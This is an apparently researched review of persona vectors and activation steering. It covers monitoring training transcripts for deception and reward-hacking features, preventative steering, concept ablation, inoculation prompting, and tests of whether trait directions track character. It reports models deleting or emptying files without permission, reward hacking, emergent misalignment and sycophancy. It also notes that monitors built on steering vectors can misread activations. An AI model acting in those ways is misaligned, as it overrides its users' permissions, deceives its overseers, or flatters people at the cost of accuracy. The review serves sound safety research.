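In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes periodically sampling transcripts during post-training and measuring features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking. Anthropic flagged a transcript if any feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. With many features, this rule will flag a lot of harmless transcripts, so Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting groups, such as fiction about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

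In one flagged transcript, the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it did so. Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could generalize into broader misbehavior. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later found something close to this with false facts. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but never used the features as a training signal.

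This system is designed to detect suspicious episodes rather than gradual change in the model's average character. In the same card, Anthropic reports using persona vectors to investigate destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, after they had happened. Vectors for rigor and systematic thinking made these actions less likely. Anthropic traced some of the aggressive behavior to training data that directly rewarded it, but had difficulty attributing the changes to any more general internal mechanism.

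Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using natural language autoencoders on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. It also reports a score for "character drift", defined as losing desirable traits during very long interactions. That score comes from an automated audit of each model's behavior, with about 4,100 investigations per model.

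## Preventative steering during fine-tuning

When a monitor shows that a dataset is pushing a model toward a bad trait, the developer can discard the data, but the same data may teach the model something useful, such as recent facts. Chen and colleagues proposed *preventative steering* for this situation. The developer adds the unwanted trait's persona vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends. Adding the "evil" vector while a model trains on malicious answers usually leaves the model less malicious than training on them without it.

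### Why adding a trait can leave less of it

Suppose a trait has a single level. The model's weights produce a level $w$, the vector supplies a further amount $s$, and the training answers are most probable when the total is 5. A simple loss with this property is

$$L = (w + s - 5)^2$$

Training can change only $w$, so it moves $w$ until $w = 5 - s$. The model starts at $w = 1$. Without the vector, $s = 0$ and training raises $w$ to 5. With a vector that supplies $s = 4$, the total is already 5 and the loss is 0, so training leaves $w$ at 1. Removing the vector then returns the total to 1.

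| During training | Total at the start | Effect of training on $w$ | Level afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | Raises it by 4 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | None | 1 |
| Add 6 | 7 | Lowers it by 2 | −1 |
| Subtract 4 | −3 | Raises it by 8 | 9 |
| Project out (hold the total at 0) | 0 | None | 1 |

Adding 4 leaves $w$ at 1 because it makes the loss 0. Projecting out also leaves $w$ at 1, but because the loss stays at 25 whatever $w$ is. A real model could still reduce that loss by fitting the answers in some other way, since it has thousands of other directions.

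A developer could instead train normally and subtract the vector at inference, when the finished model generates text. In the example, this also gives a level of 1 (5 − 4). But the weights still produce 5, so the trait comes back if anyone runs the model without the subtraction. The subtraction also disturbs activations that the model uses for other things.

### Learning new facts

Tang and colleagues cite Chen and Arditi, who ran follow-up experiments in September 2025, as the source of the advice to prefer preventative steering. Teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more, because it must learn to state things that its earlier training didn't support. Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rewritten as 20 different conversations. Accuracy on new questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%.

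They then increased each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level, about 20 on the judge's 100-point scale. Accuracy on the new facts was 37% with subtraction at inference and 79% with preventative steering. The 79% was still 14 points lower than without steering. Preventative steering largely preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, while subtraction lowered it substantially.

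Chen and Arditi also steered while training on harmless data, which consisted of correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. The evil score stayed near zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to almost zero. These drops resemble the "add 6" row of the table, where training pushes the trait below its starting level. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the model had become too reluctant to agree with people or to answer them.

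### What the vector changes in training

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B on intensely evil answers. The model's evil score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the "evil" vector added at one layer with a strength of 2. A random vector of the same length preserved 98% of the evil score, so the protection depends on the vector's direction.

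The researchers also calculated that the training loss pushed the activations toward evil without the vector and away from evil with it. After training, the steered model's own activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary training raised them by 5.7 units.

The loss on the evil answers was lowest at a strength of 0.75. Above that, the vector added more than the answers required, as in the "add 6" row, but the evil score kept falling, to 63.3 at strength 1 and 2.8 at strength 9. So at high strengths, the protection comes at least partly from the model learning to counteract the vector.

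The one-number example can't explain everything. At strength 2, the model's activations ended up below their original level along the evil direction, but many of its answers were still evil, so it must have learned some of the behavior through other directions. Grant and colleagues also trained a model without the vector and removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction. The model scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 when they left the signal unchanged. When they instead forced that part of the signal to point away from evil, the score fell to 0.5.

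Preventative steering can also keep a model from learning harmless habits. When the researchers put all the evil answers in capital letters, ordinary training made 99.4% of the model's text uppercase. Training with the vector at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and strengths of 3 or more blocked both the uppercase habit and nearly all the evil behavior. A developer who wants a model to learn a style from bad data may therefore have to accept some of the bad trait too.

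The method also did little against hallucination, which fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi had eliminated the extra hallucination, but they steered at every layer and trained on true facts, whereas Grant and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on openly fabricated answers.

### Side effects on refusal

Earlier tests of preventative steering checked whether the model kept its knowledge, but not whether it still refused harmful requests. Tang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at one layer. They tried steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Their main safety measure was the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A lower rate is safer.

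| Training data and vector | Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
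| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer on HarmBench but did little to stop them from hallucinating. Most of the safety gain came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 in every model. This may be because the alternative to making something up is often declining to answer. If the vector captures that contrast, training against it could make the model more likely to refuse.

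The improvement varied by test. At the higher strengths, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are of a different kind. In Llama, the HarmBench rate fell to 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose again, so stronger steering wasn't always safer.

Sycophancy steering had conflicting effects on safety test results. As Llama became slightly less safe on HarmBench, its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench didn't change, StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61% (lower is safer), and unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion about safety. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, so they would not have revealed the safety changes.

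Without steering (strength 0), the success rate of HarmBench attacks in each model was 43 to 53 points higher after training on hallucinated answers than after training on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data made the models less likely to refuse and that steering partly counteracted this. They didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so it's unclear how much safety each dataset removed or how much steering restored.

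Every result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals or a random vector for comparison. The drops of 39 to 85 points from hallucination steering are probably real, especially since they occurred in all three models. The sycophancy results are much less certain, because a change of four points in Llama could easily be due to chance.

### Steering away during training

If steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training reduces the trait afterward, steering away from it should increase it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. In their first run, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24% without steering to 38% at a strength of 2 and 51% at a strength of 4. Over three runs, the average rose from 24.2%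 to 49.7%. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was 15.5% to 19.4%.

This fits the "subtract 4" row of the table. The subtraction moves the model away from what fits the data, training compensates, and the compensation remains when the subtraction stops. A developer who mistakenly subtracts the direction instead of adding it could therefore double the misalignment they meant to prevent.

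Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful, but their experiment subtracted the direction rather than removing it. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, and training can offset that shift. Projecting out the direction sets every activation's component along it to zero, so training has nothing to offset. Nadaf also makes this distinction, and prevented misalignment from training on openly reckless financial advice by projecting out a persona subspace. The backfire is therefore a reason to avoid subtraction during training, but not necessarily projection.

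Drake and Eberstadt also projected out a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often as the random-direction control (8.0% versus 10.4%). This was a single run, but it suggests that projection can prevent some of the broader misalignment without stopping the model from learning to write insecure code.

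### When training uses the persona

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the fine-tuning method affects how much misalignment there is to prevent. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a malicious persona that already makes insecure code more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. They report that steering the original model toward the persona tended to lower its loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, steering in either direction changed the loss by at most 0.01.

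This doesn't make full fine-tuning safe. With bad medical advice, it made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned, and OpenAI's fully fine-tuned GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt propose checking how strongly the loss depends on the persona direction instead. Across four datasets, a stronger dependence went with more misalignment:

| Training data | Dependence of loss on the persona | Misaligned answers |
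|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky finance | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The order is perfect, but there are only four datasets, with one run for each combination of model and dataset. The team also measured the dependence after training, so these results don't show that a developer could have predicted the misalignment.

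### Projecting out a concept

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. Researchers use PCA or a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the model's activations, then interpret them to choose those associated with an unwanted concept. They project these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, but not afterward. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

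CAFT's projection has two effects. It changes the activations, which may alter what the model needs to learn, and it stops the training signal from passing through the chosen directions. The CAFT researchers later tested each effect separately in two models. In one, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, this didn't help at all, but blocking only the training signal reproduced most of the benefit. So CAFT may sometimes work like preventative steering and sometimes differently, and nobody has established what determines which effect matters more.

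The choice of directions probably matters too. In Grant and colleagues' test, blocking the training signal along the "evil" persona vector had almost no effect. A persona vector can strongly affect a model's behavior even if fine-tuning changes that behavior through other directions. CAFT, by contrast, can choose its directions by comparing activations before and after a bad fine-tuning run.

### Penalties that training gets around

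A gentler approach adds a penalty to the loss whenever an unwanted feature becomes stronger. Nadaf notes that when Chen and colleagues tried penalizing movement along a trait direction, the model came to represent the trait along other directions during training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized 20 sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For latents that bad training strengthens, the new loss is

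$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ f_k - f_k^{\,\text{original}}\big)^2$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here $f_k$ is the activity of latent $k$ in the model during training, $f_k^{\,\text{original}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A latent that stays at or below its original activity costs nothing. For latents that bad training weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

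The researchers found the latents using bad financial advice, then applied the penalty to the same 20 latents while training on six kinds of bad data. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task (giving bad advice or writing vulnerable code) fell by only 4%. The penalty was therefore much better than Nadaf's projection at preventing broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

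But when training continued for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had applied the penalty at layer 20, so they first checked whether changes in later layers were causing this. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the later layers. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated it, so the misaligned signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other latents there that could steer the model toward misalignment, and penalizing these as well kept the misalignment rate lower.

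The one-number example suggests why this happens. A penalty discourages training from raising $w$ but doesn't bring the total closer to 5, so there is still pressure to reach 5 in some other way. Adding the vector removes that pressure, at least if the strength is right.

### Inoculation prompting

A system prompt can replace the vector as the source of the trait during training. Two teams introduced this method, called *inoculation prompting*, in 2025. The training examples include an instruction to behave badly, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant," and developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model. The educational control in the original insecure-code experiment worked similarly, because the request explained why the answer contained a security hole.

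Drake and Eberstadt told Qwen2.5-32B during training that the insecure code was a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. The prompt also partly kept the model from learning to write insecure code, which it did about 10% of the time after training, compared with 28% without the prompt.

Prompts and vectors affect training differently. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, prompts asking for evil lowered the loss on evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while the vector at strength 2 raised it to 3.97. The prompts therefore fit the usual explanation better, because they make the bad answers less surprising. But the vector was much better at removing a trait the model already had. When the researchers trained an already evil model on more evil answers, the vector lowered its evil score by 61.0 points compared with ordinary training, and the prompts lowered it by 0.7.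 Using one fixed prompt instead of rotating among three worked better, but still removed much less of the trait than the vector did.

Nadaf calculated how inoculation changes the first training step's push toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions. A framing that made the bad behavior unsurprising reduced the push, and its effect was about ten times that of scrambled text of the same length. But Nadaf didn't train the model to the end and check its answers. The first step may not predict the result of full training, because the weight changes in fully trained misaligned models had a much weaker effect on the same measure than a first step on insecure code did. The result supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that this framing prevents misalignment.

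*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation in production reinforcement learning and reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%.

The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the trait may remain available under the right prompt, as Dubiński and colleagues found with the educational version of the insecure code. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt telling the model *not* to do what the inoculation prompt asked could bring the trait back. Inoculation also works poorly when the original model won't or can't follow the instruction. For example, a prompt asking for hate speech doesn't protect a model that refuses to produce it.

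Riché and colleagues instead train a small LoRA adapter on the bad trait alone, attach it with its weights frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first adapter. The method needs only examples of the trait, so it also worked for hate speech and for a cipher the model couldn't write on request. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did.

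### Comparing the defenses

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. One was a KL penalty, which discourages any change in the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Another mixed in 5% harmless examples that misaligned models found especially improbable. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training subject:

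| Method | Medical data: general | Medical data: in subject | Legal data: general | Legal data: in subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| "Evil" vector during training | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 |

Across four datasets, preventative steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%. It also prevented much of the misbehavior in the training subject, so some of the protection comes from the model learning less of the data. Most developers would welcome this, but it is a drawback for researchers trying to separate misbehavior in the training subject from general misalignment. The selected examples reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and left misbehavior in the training subject almost unchanged.

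It is hard to say which method is best overall. Kaczér and colleagues ranked their selected examples first, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty beat both steering and inoculation, and Riché and colleagues found that their adapters offered the best trade-offs. Each team probably knew its own method best and tuned it most carefully. Riché and colleagues also report that the ranking varied a lot across their nine setups and that the averages were very uncertain.

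Preventative steering clearly failed in one setting, when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at math. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% when they added the "evil" vector at strength 1 and fell to 38% at strength 5. The model still reached 91% when they used an inoculation prompt instead. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, and a strongly steered model may write too few good ones. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model imitates fixed answers, which the vector doesn't change.

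## Do trait directions capture character or surface style?

Monitoring and preventative steering both depend on trait directions tracking a model's character. But a villain's answers differ from an assistant's in tone as well as in what they recommend, and a direction computed as a difference of means includes both differences. Some effects of steering look like style, such as the sarcasm produced by steering with several GPT-4o latents and the mystical speech produced by steering far from the assistant along the Assistant Axis.

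If a direction captures character, it should change what a model chooses as well as how it sounds. For example, a generosity vector should make the model give more away, not just write warmly about giving. The direction should also be detectable when the wording of an answer is held fixed, and it should keep working when the topic, persona or setting changes. Researchers have tried all of these tests, but rarely on the same vector.

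### The same words from a different writer

Nadaf's contrastive teacher forcing keeps an answer's wording the same for a reckless writer and a cautious one, so tone and vocabulary can't explain why the activations differ. Nadaf also built style and topic subspaces this way, using 12 pairs of descriptions for each kind of contrast.

Style subspaces overlap more across the four subject domains than persona subspaces do (0.801 against 0.513). This doesn't show that trait directions capture style, because the figures compare style with style and persona with persona. Formal writing differs from casual writing in much the same way in medicine and in code, while reckless medical advice has less in common with reckless programming. Any contrast that varies little between subjects will score high on this measure, whatever it represents.

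Comparing persona with style directly is a better test of whether persona is a form of style. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional "core" for each kind of contrast, then measured the overlap between the cores. If the persona core lay entirely inside the style core, the overlap would be 1. It was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The persona core's overlap with the topic core was 0.097. Both overlaps were below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance.

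The stylistic part is still substantial. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0016, so the persona and style subspaces overlap more than 100 times as much as chance would predict. The overlap equals about one and a half of the persona core's eight dimensions. This may be because people who give reckless advice also tend to write in a particular way.

The 82% also depends on which styles Nadaf included, because any style missing from the 12 pairs would count as outside the style core. The figure measures geometry rather than influence on behavior, so steering could still work mainly through the smaller stylistic part. Injecting the persona direction with that part removed would test this.

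### Generous words and generous choices

Economic games can measure a model's choices separately from its tone. In the dictator game, a player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to a partner who has no say. *Persona Vectors in Games* reports that Qwen 2.5-7B gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. The model's language also changed, with the word "kind" appearing about once per answer under this steering and almost never without it.

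A model's decision is also text, so the vector might change only the tone of the answer. A generous number might then follow from that tone, because a paragraph about kindness usually ends with one. Asking the steered model for the amount alone, with no explanation, would be a cleaner test.

The study's forgiveness vector is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't support the view that trait directions capture character either. In one game, the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it before. Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness score but made the model's choices *less* forgiving. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious 30 dollars or so, whereas the unsteered model tended to sympathize with the partner and focus on what both could gain. The amounts therefore don't simply follow the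 warmth of the prose. But because the vector makes the model sound more forgiving and act less so, it seems to represent talk about forgiveness better than forgiveness itself.

Even the altruism vector affected what the model wrote more than how much money it offered in some games. When the model had to compensate a partner for a past loss, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled its altruism rating but raised its offer by only half. Steering strongly away from altruism sometimes increased the model's offers, so selfishness may not be the opposite end of the same direction. All these results come from one small model.

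Steering hardly changed a larger model's behavior in a similar game. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's willingness to trust and cooperate, steered Qwen3-32B along a direction that combined the published role and trait vectors. The researchers set the strength at one and two times the natural gap between the original model and two altered versions of it. The amount sent in a trust game changed by at most 9 cents. This shows that a model's position among personas needn't determine its choices. It doesn't contradict the altruism result, because the direction wasn't designed to represent generosity and the natural gap may have been small.

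Tone matters less in tool calls, and the five agent vectors described earlier clearly changed those calls. With the tool-use vector, for example, 88% of the model's calls were web searches. But the vectors' names were a poor guide to their effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports that the autonomy vector had a slightly larger effect on the measure of tool use (1.00 standard deviations) than on autonomy (0.94).

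### The same trait in different personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML in 2026, extracted them again after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they matched differences in how well the vectors steered the model and how well probes detected the trait. Developers most need a monitor when the model has moved away from the assistant character, but a monitor built on vectors from that character may work worst then.

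*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas, and in Gemma, steering along its direction changed those choices. The direction seems to represent how much the current character wants something, whoever that character is. This is good evidence that some directions capture more than the speaking style of a single character. But a general preference isn't a trait, and two characters who want opposite things can share this direction.

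A model may not use a direction to produce its answers, even when the direction's reading changes with the persona. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this with probes that estimate whether a model represents a statement as true. When models from four families played a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also shifted toward "true".

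Most of the persona's effect on the model's answers does not seem to come from changing what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. Another probe, at the position where the answer begins, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and the tests used only linear probes, which could have missed truth represented in another form.

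To separate what is true from what a character would say, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed, such as Aristotle's view that the Sun orbits the Earth, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so they differ only in whether the character should endorse them, as the researchers explain in a post about the work, *When role playing do models believe what they say*. If a truth probe rates the two kinds differently, it is responding to the character as well as to present-day truth. Models might represent a character's beliefs separately from the truth, and their answers might depend more on those beliefs, but Ghosh's results don't establish this. If traits behave as truth did in Ghosh's test, an honesty monitor's reading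 could change even though the direction it measures has little effect on what the model says.

### From chat to tool use

The setting can matter as much as the persona. Even within chat, a system prompt describing an extravert was enough to cancel the visible effect of Big Five steering. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested a larger change by applying directions extracted in ordinary chat to the same models running as agents, which reasoned and called simulated tools over several turns. The directions controlled refusal rather than a persona trait, but the steering method was the usual one.

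Pinto steered each model at many strengths in both settings and estimated the strength that produced half the full effect:

| Model | Goal of steering | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as an agent | Agent strength relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | More refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
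| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

The strengths are in different units for each model, so only the last column can be compared across models. The directions still worked in agents, and Pinto estimated almost equal maximum effects for the two settings. But most models needed less steering as agents, while Llama needed more.

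Testing a vector at only one strength can be misleading. In Llama, the vector's effect on the agent was 7% of its effect in chat at one strength and 111% at a higher one. A researcher could conclude that the vector hardly transfers to agents or that it works better in them, depending on which strength they tried.

Pinto also tested possible explanations for the shift. Activations were smaller in the agent setting, which would make a fixed push relatively stronger. But they were smaller in every model tested, including Llama, so this can't explain why Llama needed a stronger push. In one model, Pinto extracted the direction again from agent prompts instead of chat, and the shift remained, so the original direction's source doesn't fully explain it. The increase in Llama is less certain than the decreases elsewhere because it was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for which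 strengths to include.

An agent's transcript looks very different from a chat, so a direction that works in both probably captures more than chat style. Refusal might transfer more easily than warmth or humor, though, because developers train models to refuse in many settings. Developers can't assume that a steering strength chosen in chat will be right for an agent.

### Is sycophancy one thing?

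A direction can pass all these tests and still combine several behaviors under one name. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviors that a sycophancy vector might affect. *Sycophantic agreement* is agreeing with a claim the model knows is wrong, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 when the model knows the answer is 6. *Genuine agreement* is agreeing with a correct claim. *Sycophantic praise* is flattering the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whether or not their claim is correct.

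The team used simple arithmetic and factual questions to compute a direction for each behavior as a difference of means. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with something true and for giving in were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed close to perpendicular to both throughout the network. So the model first represents agreement in general and only distinguishes the two kinds in later layers.

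Steering tests whether the model also uses these directions separately. The team added each vector at one layer at a time (or subtracted it, for genuine agreement). The table gives the average change in the intended behavior, followed by the largest average change in either of the others, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
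| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each vector mostly changed its target behavior. On harder questions that invite common misconceptions, the effects were still selective but less so. The evidence on praise is weaker because neither of the more realistic benchmarks was designed to measure it.

If some of the flattering examples contain praise and others contain false agreement, their average includes part of the direction for each, which would explain why a single sycophancy vector works. Adding this vector increases both behaviors, and subtracting it may also reduce agreement with users who are right.

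Sycophantic agreement may have separate parts in some models but not in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared how models give in to user pushback on facts and on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other behavior about as well as its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed how often Llama gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the fact vector changed it by only 19.

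This difference is useful for steering. Steering Llama with one combined vector cut how often it gave in on opinions to 14% at best, while two vectors with separately chosen strengths cut it to 7%. For facts, the gap was smaller, with 11% for one vector and 9% for two. The same trait name can therefore refer to nearly one direction in one model and at least two in another.

### A skeptic's vector against sycophancy

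Vectors that weren't built to target sycophancy can also reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared three role vectors from the Assistant Axis collection (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The models chose between two answers to philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion. The team measured how much more probability the model assigned to the answer that matched the user's opinion than to the other answer.

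On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. None had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the purpose-built vector. When steered toward Skeptic or Judge, Qwen gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims in a small test, so these vectors didn't just make it contradict everything.

The role vectors may capture character, since a skeptic is the kind of person who doesn't flatter. But the 98% figure for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average. The purpose-built vector had the same problem. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect and the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations better, so the 68% figure is more convincing evidence that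 the direction matters.

Other results suggest that the role names explain only part of the effect. Steering toward agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Steering toward the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from them. In one example, the Skeptic vector made Gemma write that it "must respectfully disagree" with the user but didn't change which of the two answers it chose.

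### Many vectors with the same effect

Two nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects are less strange than they seem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, proved that a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector, at least when steering is weak enough for its effect to be roughly linear. Under that assumption, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by

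$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the outputs, then $Jv_0 = 0$, and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

So $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ steers the model exactly as $v$ does. In the earlier toy example, the flattery vector was (2, 1, 2). If the outputs didn't depend on the second entry, (2, 6, 2) would steer identically, although its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.70.

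The proof requires directions that don't affect the outputs, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also tested five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two small models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector had a small average effect of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This is weak evidence for rival trait vectors, because if the added vector does nothing, the original vector still produces the whole steering effect.

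They also compared each difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects. This could mean that quite different vectors can steer the same trait, but the effects would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment much.

The proof does undermine the claim that a vector that steers a trait well must be *the* model's representation of that trait. It also makes cosine similarities harder to interpret. Two vectors can look unrelated and still share the part that affects the output, so, as Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge, the low similarity between the Skeptic vector and the sycophancy vector doesn't show that they work differently. Nadaf's 82% has a similar limitation, because it counts directions whether or not later layers use them.

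Even if other vectors would steer a model equally well, steering can still be used to control it, and the evidence that sycophancy has separable parts still holds. If one vector changes praise and another changes agreement, directions that have no effect can't explain the difference. A difference of means is also still a definite summary of the answers used to compute it.

Monitoring is more vulnerable than steering, because vectors that steer identically can give different readings. The activations (1, 5, 0) and (1, 1, 2) both have a projection of 2.3 on the original flattery vector, but their projections on (2, 6, 2) are 4.8 and 1.8. Steering tests wouldn't distinguish the two vectors, yet a monitor using the original would rate the two answers as equally flattering, while one using (2, 6, 2) would rate the first as more flattering. A vector used for monitoring therefore needs its own test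 on labeled answers.

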